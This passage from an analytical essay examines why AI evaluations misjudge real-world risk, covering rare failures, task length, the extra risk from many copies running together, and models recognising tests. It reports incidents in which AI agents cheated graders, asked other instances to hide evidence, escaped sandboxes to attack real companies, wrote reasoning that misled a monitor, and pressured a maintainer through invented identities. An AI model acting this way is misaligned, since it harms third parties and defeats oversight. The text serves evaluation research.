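The trial's results also apply only to the models it tested. Companies have released several generations of models since mid-2025, and users have had more time to learn what to ask. Applying the results to a model from late 2026 is extrapolation, as when engineers used Crater for a large piece of foam. Evaluators could rerun a written test on each new model within days, but this trial took a summer in the laboratory and another half a year to publish, by which time the models it tested were out of date.

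### Open-world evaluations

Another way to include real difficulties is to give an AI agent one long task in the real world and study closely what it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this an open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, and they started a project, CRUX, to run such evaluations regularly. They argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate an agent's ability. Developers can train a model on any task defined precisely enough to mark automatically, which raises scores. But an agent may also fail because it can't get past a website's check for human users, which has little to do with the ability under test.

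In CRUX's first evaluation, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which included producing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing the company's review. The agent succeeded, but it needed one avoidable human intervention because it had forgotten where it had stored some login details. It also invented a telephone number for the review form. An automatic check for a published app would have recorded a success and missed the false number.

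The evaluation cost about $1,000. Writing the app cost only $25, and the agent spent the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Larger tasks cost more. An experiment in which Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) cost about $20,000, so repeating it a hundred times would cost about $2 million.

Open-world evaluations are expensive, so evaluators usually run each one only once or a few times. One success in one attempt shows that the agent can do the task, but an agent that succeeds only 5 per cent of the time could also produce that result. Kapoor and colleagues therefore don't recommend such evaluations for ranking models or estimating reliability. They also mention other limits. Someone has to read very long logs and may miss things. Websites change, so nobody can repeat the same test a year later. People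 may help the agent past obstacles, which makes it harder to tell how much it did alone.

Open-world evaluations are most useful as early warnings. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, so that the company could prepare for agents submitting apps in large numbers. Evaluators can't test an agent's hacking ability by attacking a real company without its permission, so they still depend largely on simulations for this.

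### A test without defenders and with a small budget

Suppose a company tests its model on a simulated network without defenders, with a limit of 10 million tokens. (All the numbers are invented.) The model succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts. The company wants to conclude that an attacker with 100 million tokens would succeed against a defended network less than 25 per cent of the time.

A larger budget multiplies the success rate by some factor *b*, and defenders multiply it by some factor *d*. If the two effects don't influence each other, the real success rate is

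20% × *b* × *d*

and the test understates the danger if *bd* is above 1 and overstates it if *bd* is below 1. From earlier tests, the company believes that *b* is between 1.5 and 3 and that *d* is between 0.2 and 0.9. Measuring one of them isn't enough.

| What the company has measured | Real success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither factor | 6% to 54% |
| Budget only, *b* = 2 | 8% to 36% |
| Defenders only, *d* = 0.6 | 18% to 36% |
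| Both | 24% |

In each of the first three rows, the real rate could be above or below the test's 20 per cent, and above or below the limit of 25 per cent. A company that calls its test cautious because it had no defenders is guessing, and so is a critic who calls it reckless because of its small budget. When both factors are measured, the real rate is 24 per cent, so the test understated the danger by 4 points but its conclusion narrowly holds.

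Even that answer assumes that defenders reduce the success rate by the same proportion whatever the budget. If they lock the attacker out in the first hour, the other 90 million tokens make no difference and the real rate is 12 per cent. If a large budget lets the model recover from most of what the defenders do, *d* might rise to 0.75 and the real rate to 30 per cent, above the limit. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw something like each case. In the military exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 blocked the attacker, which then tried for six hours to get back in and failed. At the technology company, the attacker took three times as long as it did without a defender but still got control of the user accounts. The test therefore has to include the defenders and the large budget together.

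## Rare failures, long tasks and many copies

Some failures appear only at the scale of real use, and even a test with realistic defenders and a large budget is much smaller than that. Before release, a company might run its model a few thousand times, one copy at a time, on tasks that would take a person a day at most. After release, users may send it billions of requests, give it projects that last for weeks and run thousands of copies at once.

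### What zero failures show

Suppose a company runs its model 3,000 times and sees no harmful failure. Let *p* be the chance of a failure on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

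*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes *n* test runs without a failure, the statisticians' rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3/*n* on its failure rate. A model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. For 3,000 clean runs the bound is one failure in 1,000 runs, so a million uses could still bring up to 1,000 failures. The true number may be zero, because the rule gives only an upper bound. A company that wants to promise fewer than 10 failures in a million uses needs 300,000 clean runs.

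Three thousand runs can also provide much less information than 3,000 independent runs would. If evaluators wrote 30 prompts and ran each one 100 times, and failures depend mainly on the prompt, they have effectively sampled only 30 cases. Up to 10 per cent of prompts could then cause failures. The bound also assumes that the evaluators notice every failure. If their automatic checker catches only half, the bound for 3,000 runs doubles to one in 500.

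### Failure rates too low to test

For the most dangerous failures, testing requires an impractically large number of runs. Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which concerns the software that controls aircraft and reactors. A typical requirement is that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. Software that just meets it fails about once in 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure, and one running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than 10 copies.

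Engineers might hope to avoid the wait by measuring how fast the software improves as they remove bugs, then extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after testers had removed one bug, and on 0.08 per cent after they had removed six. A straight line through the logarithms of these failure rates reaches the flight requirement after 23 bugs are removed. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Even this calculation relies on the generous assumption that the line stays straight far beyond the six bugs in the data.

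The argument is weaker for chatbots than for flight controls, because copies of a chatbot are cheap and work fast. To show that fewer than one answer in a million is harmful, evaluators need 3 million answers with no harmful ones among them, which would cost $30,000 at an assumed price of one cent each. AISI's long hacking runs cost an average of $10 each, so 3 million of them would cost $30 million. The problem remains even when answers are cheap, because a popular model handles billions of requests a day, and a failure rate of one in a billion would still produce a few failures daily.

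### Forecasting from near misses

A test with no failures may still contain near misses. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100, a single try will probably show a refusal, but repeated tries will reveal the weakness. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, used such near misses to predict failures in deployments far larger than the test.

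1. Collect a set of test queries, perhaps 1,000, that resemble the queries people will send in use.
2. For each query, estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. Evaluators can sample many answers or, for one specified answer, calculate its probability directly from the model.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and convert each one, *p*, to the score −ln(−ln *p*). Fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
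4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the most dangerous one in 100,000.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions take one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the one that produces a straight line here. If *Q* is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, the line implies that −ln *Q* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In this invented example, it halves:

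| One query in | −ln *Q* | Chance that this query produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

The evaluators measure the first two rows and forecast the others. If all queries follow this pattern, a test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have about a 9 per cent chance of showing a failure, while 100,000 queries in use would produce about nine failures. If the test showed no failures, the rule of three would give only an upper limit of 300 for that number.

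Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used four models, tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Many of these probabilities were tiny, and the average errors were below 2 percentage points.

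Those experiments mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as useful if it contained a key word. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the most dangerous query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

In the main experiments, the forecasts were too low only 34 per cent of the time, so they usually erred on the cautious side. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72 per cent of the time. But Crater also had a record of erring on the cautious side, and only for small debris. Jones and colleagues expect to be able to forecast for billions of queries because this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. However, a billion queries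 is six factors of ten more than a test of 1,000, and they had checked at most three.

Their method also assumes that queries during deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers break this assumption by changing their requests until something works. If every test query is in the present tense, the ten highest probabilities do not show how the model responds to the past tense. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from earlier use or from a small trial release, which helps more with ordinary users than with inventive attackers. They also suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, when evaluators can see what people ask.

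### Tasks longer than the test

More runs can't make up for runs that are too short. Suppose an agent starts to ignore one of its instructions after ten hours, when a summary has replaced the part of its record that contained the instruction. A million ten-minute tests would miss this failure, just as the transformer's short test runs missed the effects of a long load.

METR measures how AI models cope with longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. As with AISI's horizon for hacking, the length is the time a skilled person needs, which is usually several times longer than the model takes. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, runs the model about six times on each task and fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer.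 A simple version of such a curve, where *t* is the length of the task and *h* the horizon, is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*)

With a horizon of 8 hours, this model succeeds at half of 8-hour tasks and 80 per cent of 2-hour tasks. It reaches 99 per cent only for tasks of about 5 minutes. (The real curve has a second constant that sets how steeply it falls.) METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 50 per cent figure is useful for judging whether a criminal who can retry might get a model to finish a harmful project, but it is little help to someone who needs the model to work every time.

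METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that evaluators need both tasks a model solves and tasks it fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's estimate of 12 hours for this length had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly everything, this length lies beyond the longest tasks. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating task length to success rate, and the test gives hardly any upper bound on the model's ability.

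In that situation, the result can depend on how evaluators score runs on a few long tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs.

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
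|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability unless it could have solved all of them without cheating. Discarding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

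METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The trend is reasonable evidence about a typical new model but poor evidence against a sudden jump, because assuming that the trend continues already means assuming that no jump occurred.

In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement.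 When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Adding longer tasks to a benchmark suite raises the maximum task length it can measure, but doesn't make it representative of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the length of tasks that models can complete on benchmarks with figures that Google and OpenAI have released about their own staff's use of AI. He reports that models succeeded 80 per cent of the time at real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His estimates from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly 6 and 9 hours.

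Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's professionals start without any knowledge of the project, and by Naam's account an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster. A task that METR would count as two hours could therefore count as 12 minutes inside a company. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability because METR hadn't measured the newest models. The remaining factor of three or four is too uncertain to use as a correction, but it is in the direction one would expect if real work contains difficulties that the tests leave out.

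### Copies that fail together

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some added to the congestion while they waited for a response. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

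The account comes from the company and omits the number of requests and the length of the delays. According to outside reports, cars did get stuck. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Testing one car wouldn't reveal the problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day 10 requests arrive each minute, and nearly every car gets its answer in about half a minute. During a power cut 60 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant, even though each car behaves exactly as it did in the test.

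Waymo says that its confirmation rule dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. That was poor evidence that the rule would work in a larger one, because a queue hardly forms until requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can proceed more decisively. This reduces requests but also removes some of the human checks that the company had introduced out of caution.

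The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. That is hard if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, but those miles weren't independent trials of how the fleet performs in a large power cut. If 1,000 cars drive for three days, they produce 3,000 car-days, but the evaluator has a sample of only three for a failure that depends on what happens in the city that day. With a sample that small, the rule of three gives no useful bound on the failure's probability. Copies of an AI model can also fail from a shared cause, as reactors on one site can in a flood. An attacker who finds a wording that defeats one copy's safeguards can use it against all of them.

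Using different software for each copy helps less than it seems. Butler and Finelli examined the common practice of having separate teams write versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions won't fail on the same input. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 inputs and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same input once in 100 million. But to confirm that rate, testers would need about 300 million clean trials of the pair, which is the testing the calculation was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli also found the arguments for assuming independence too weak.

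AI agents can influence one another more directly than cars can, because they exchange messages. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol mentions incidents at OpenAI, including some in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An evaluator who runs one agent alone can't observe whether a second one would comply. The test also omits the effect of many agents competing for human attention, since a reviewer who reads everything one agent does can't do the same for a thousand.

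Adding other AI systems to a test can reverse its result, as the AI defenders did on the smallest network that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested. Those systems were opponents, but agents that help one another could shift the result the other way.

Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of the closed computer environment it works in. A test of one agent will almost certainly show no escape, and even 100 separate tests will show none about 90 per cent of the time. If 1,000 agents run at once, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one finds a way out. On average, one agent will escape if they can't communicate. But if they share a message board, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the first to escape can post its method for the other 999 to use.

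## AI systems that behave differently under test

Unlike a bridge, which bends the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, some systems respond to signs that they are being tested. The evaluator then fails to account for the influence of the test itself, which is present in every test run and absent from ordinary use.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

American regulators relied on a laboratory test to approve diesel cars. In the test, the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The test measures nitrogen oxides, gases that harm health. UBC Wiki gives the legal limit as 0.043 grams per kilometre.

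Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them along motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. Two of the cars also went through the laboratory test. CAFEE (2019), the research centre at West Virginia University that ran the study, later identified the cars.

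| Car | Laboratory result in grams per kilometre | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on mountain roads |

In the laboratory, the Jetta emitted about half the legal limit. On the road, it emitted roughly 0.65 to 1.5 grams per kilometre, 30 to 70 times its laboratory result.

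Roads have hills and traffic that the laboratory lacks, so a gap of this kind doesn't prove that anyone cheated. But the laboratory test starts with a cold engine, which normally raises emissions, while the engines on the road were already warm. That difference should have made emissions lower on the road. The UK government also found a large gap in its own testing programme, even when cars on a test track followed the laboratory's pattern of speeds. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested.

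In September 2015 the US government accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned on the full emissions controls only during tests, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States. A week after the accusation, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for this kind of software.

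Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the problem. The laboratory had measured the Jetta twice and the Passat three times, and the results varied little between runs.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

An AI model may also respond to signs of a test, even if nobody programmed it to. *Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. The term need not imply consciousness, since Volkswagen's software recognised tests without being conscious.

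Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests. It misbehaves in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises and in 10 per cent of the rest. Write *r* for the share of tests it recognises, *g* for its rate of misbehaviour in those, and *h* for its rate otherwise. The evaluators will measure

*rg* + (1 − *r*)*h* = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

If real use never looks like a test, the model misbehaves there 10 per cent of the time. With 1,000 test runs, the 95 per cent interval around the measured rate is about 1.8 to 3.8 per cent. With 100,000 runs it narrows to about 2.7 to 2.9 per cent, so the evaluators become more certain of a figure less than a third of the true rate.

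Very different models can get the same score. Each of these has a measured rate of 2.8 per cent:

| Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour in recognised tests | Misbehaviour otherwise, and so in use |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 10% |
| 98% | 1% | 91% |
| 80% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 3% | 2% |

Real use may sometimes look like a test too, for instance when a user asks an oddly artificial question. If the model mistakes a share *u* of real use for a test, the measured rate minus the rate in use is

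(*r* − *u*)(*g* − *h*)

For the model in the first row, *u* is zero and the difference is 0.8 × (1% − 10%) = −7.2 percentage points. The difference is zero if recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, or if the model mistakes real use for a test as often as it recognises the tests.

In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for the difference between a model's behaviour under test and in use, and ask which safety conclusions still hold despite it. If a company sets a limit of 5 per cent on misbehaviour, a model that misbehaves 2.8 per cent of the time under test passes by 2.2 points, even if it misbehaves 10 per cent of the time in use. A conclusion that the model *can* do something still holds, but a conclusion about how often it will do so in use needs a separate measurement.

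An average misbehavior rate over test-like and use-like conditions can't show whether a model behaves differently in the two. A model that always misbehaves in one and never in the other has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. Evaluators therefore have to report the two rates separately, and they need conditions that the model doesn't classify as a test.

### Evidence from current models

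*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines six open-weight models. In each, internal activity at some stage of processing differed between evaluation and ordinary use.

Anthropic has also looked for test recognition in its own models, using a tool that translates their internal activity into text. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the text indicated recognition of a test in about 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, in 16 per cent of the runs in a test of destructive coding, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Models' output also sometimes includes remarks that they seem to be in a test. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model, reports such remarks in about 9 per cent of transcripts from one evaluation of the model's conduct.

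Vishwarupe and colleagues infer that models recognise tests much more often than they mention doing so. That may be true, but these figures come from different tests, and a well-known set of coding problems may be easier for a model to recognise.

If the measured recognition rates are accurate, they limit how far a test can understate misbehaviour. Even if all the misbehaviour occurred in tests the model didn't recognise, its rate in those tests would be the overall rate divided by the share of tests it didn't recognise. A model that recognises 16 per cent of tests and misbehaves in 2.8 per cent of them therefore misbehaves in at most 2.8 / 0.84 ≈ 3.3 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise. With the same misbehaviour rate and 80 per cent recognition, the bound is 14 per cent. The argument fails if the tool used to detect recognition misses some of it. It also fails if the model mostly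 recognises the tests that tempt it to misbehave, because the remaining tests then understate its rate in use.

Better evidence comes from changing a model's awareness of being tested and measuring the effect on its behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, did this in a study of "scheming", in which a model secretly acts against the wishes of its developers or users. After they trained models not to take such covert actions, the measured rate fell. They then intervened in the models' reasoning. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert actions became more frequent when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being tested, and less frequent when they introduced them. So awareness of being tested was a cause of the models' good behaviour in the tests.

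The training had also made the models more aware of their situation, which could account for part of the improvement. In the worked example, if training raised the share of tests the model recognises from 80 to 95 per cent and changed nothing else, the measured rate of misbehaviour would fall from 2.8 to 1.45 per cent. The developer would report that training had nearly halved misbehaviour, while the rate in use would still be 10 per cent. The study doesn't show that this happened. Suppressing a model's thoughts about tests isn't the same as putting it into real use, as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, so the rate in use remains unknown.

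A model's awareness that it is being tested can also inflate its score for ability. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while answering very specific questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research, had guessed that they came from a benchmark. It worked out which benchmark, found the answer key and used it. Answers obtained this way would make the model look better at researching ordinary questions than it is, whereas awareness in a test for covert actions would make those actions look rarer than they are.

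Evidence from real use doesn't have this weakness, and reviewers already rely on it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. But a few weeks of use provide only weak evidence about misbehaviour that is rare or hard to notice.

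### Tests that look like games

Evidence that a model recognises a test doesn't by itself show that the test result is wrong, because the model may note that a task looks artificial and still do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic, for example, did not pair its measurements of internal activity with measurements of behaviour under matching conditions of real use. To find out whether recognition matters, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose rerunning the same tasks under conditions close to real use, then removing the suspicious features one at a time to see which ones change the behaviour.

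A model can also behave differently in a test than in real use without recognising that it is being tested. AISI measured how readily models flatter or agree with users, and found a gap of 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways. If a test consists of questions and users mostly make statements, the result will be wrong for a reason unrelated to test awareness, and discarding every transcript in which the model mentions a test won't correct it.

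Recognising a test might even make a model behave worse. Someone who would never rob a bank may do so in a video game, and a model may attack a company in a test because it has good reason to think that the company is fictional. The last row of the earlier table describes such a model. It misbehaves in 3 per cent of the tests it recognises and in only 2 per cent of other cases, so its test score of 2.8 per cent overstates the risk.

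This more comforting interpretation depends on whether the model can tell a game from reality. A model that treats real companies as part of a game will do as much harm as one that attacks them knowingly. In several 2026 tests, models that were supposed to attack simulated companies could reach real ones.

### Agents that attacked Hugging Face

When evaluators let a model attack a simulated network, they also rely on the conclusion that the test will not affect anyone outside it. This proved false at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks, in environments meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

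OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents reached the internet, exchanged messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their reasoning was to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of that program didn't contain the check they were worried about, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

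These agents knew they were in an evaluation and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, to pass it. Some noted that the company was outside their task but carried on, while others refused to take part. Awareness of a test therefore doesn't always restrain a model, although it did in the study of covert actions.

The choice of tasks also mattered. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A test with fewer impossible tasks might have shown much less of this behaviour, although real users also ask for things that can't be done.

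OpenAI had tested the environment and believed it was secure, but it still had unknown flaws. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but hadn't applied them to these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs. One team had seen an agent post messages and reach the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't grasp what this meant, and the evaluations resumed.

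After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Running the model with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the evaluation overstated the danger of the released product, which has protections that the evaluation left out. But the comparison comes from another test, which a model might also recognise.

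### Anthropic's second look at its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The security company Irregular had built the tests, and the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The model did have internet access because the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither had checked.

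The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 obtained several hundred rows of a company's data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it didn't stop on that account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It considered that this might be the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
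- An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had believed what they were told. On this comforting reading, the models misbehaved only because they thought they were in a game. Anthropic later widened its search to another 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found only one more incident of similar severity, bringing the total to four. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* dates that incident, which the original review had missed, to January 2026.

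By then, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic had changed its explanation and attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards the convenient conclusion. The company showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, without the surrounding task. The copies judged the outputs to come from real systems in 79 per cent of cases. During the incident, the model had recognised this in only 1 per cent of its actions.

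Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it mostly behaved as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. If it had attacked because it believed the targets were simulated, weakening that belief should have changed its behavior more. The replays don't fully reproduce the original conditions, and automatic graders did most of the classification. The replays are still better evidence than the July explanation, which relied on what the model had written about its own beliefs.

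The same written reasoning misled a monitor. The monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the model's actions as reckless when it read only the actions, but about 1 per cent when it also read the reasoning.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, because an attacker would have it and AISI wanted to measure what the models could really do. It also had the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models in July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

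Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, ended all the runs within an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm.

Agents misbehaved in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21 per cent) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't reliable estimates of how often either model misbehaves. Some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI calls the evidence on whether the agents thought they were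 in a test "a mixed picture".

The three organisations had relied on different assumptions, and their remedies differ accordingly.

| | Assumption | What nobody had checked | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The environment kept agents offline and apart | What the agents were reasoning about during these evaluations | Stronger isolation, and monitoring of all training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools |
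| Anthropic | The environment had no internet connection | Whether the connection was really closed | Wider monitoring and stricter checks on outside companies that build tests |
| AISI | Models would use the internet only to fetch the tools they needed | Whether a judgement made about earlier models still held | Finer limits on internet access, live monitoring, and checks that each task has a permitted solution |

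Some of these remedies make the results harder to apply to real use. Anthropic thinks that its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated which systems they were allowed to attack. But a model can also tell from a list of permitted targets that it is in an exercise, and a closed network lacks many things that a real attacker could use. These measures can protect outsiders, but they increase *r* and make the test less realistic. Monitoring that the model can't detect has neither effect.

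## How evaluators can deal with what they left out

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI learned what their tests had left out only after agents had reached real organisations. Reactor engineers have procedures for finding such omissions beforehand. They list what might matter, then decide whether to model, bound or test each missing item, allow a margin for it, or keep the system away from it. AI developers already do some of this, while other parts have only been proposed.

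### Ranking what might matter

A *phenomena identification and ranking table* lists the processes that could plausibly affect an accident and ranks them by importance. Hanson, Wilson and colleagues, in *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*, describe an early table for L-Reactor, a US government reactor at Savannah River. It covered an accident in which a large coolant pipe breaks completely in two.

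1. Describe the accident and divide it into phases. In the first two seconds or so, the danger is that the flow of coolant becomes unstable. After that, everything depends on the emergency cooling.
2. Specify the reactor, because even similar reactors differ in their pumps, pipes and fuel.
3. Choose a measure of safety. For the first phase, the experts could have asked whether the fuel would keep a shape that water can cool, which would have allowed the most power. They doubted that experiments could supply enough data for that, so they chose the point at which large steam bubbles form. This may be stricter than necessary, but engineers can check it.
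4. List the plausible phenomena in each part of the reactor, and rank each from 1 to 9 by its influence on that measure.

In the first phase, water flashing into steam ranked 9, a delay in the safety rods 8 and gas dissolved in the water 3. The ranks depend on the phase, and pump performance ranked 5 in the first but 7 in the second. Only about 27 per cent of the phenomena ranked 5 or higher, so analysts could concentrate on those.

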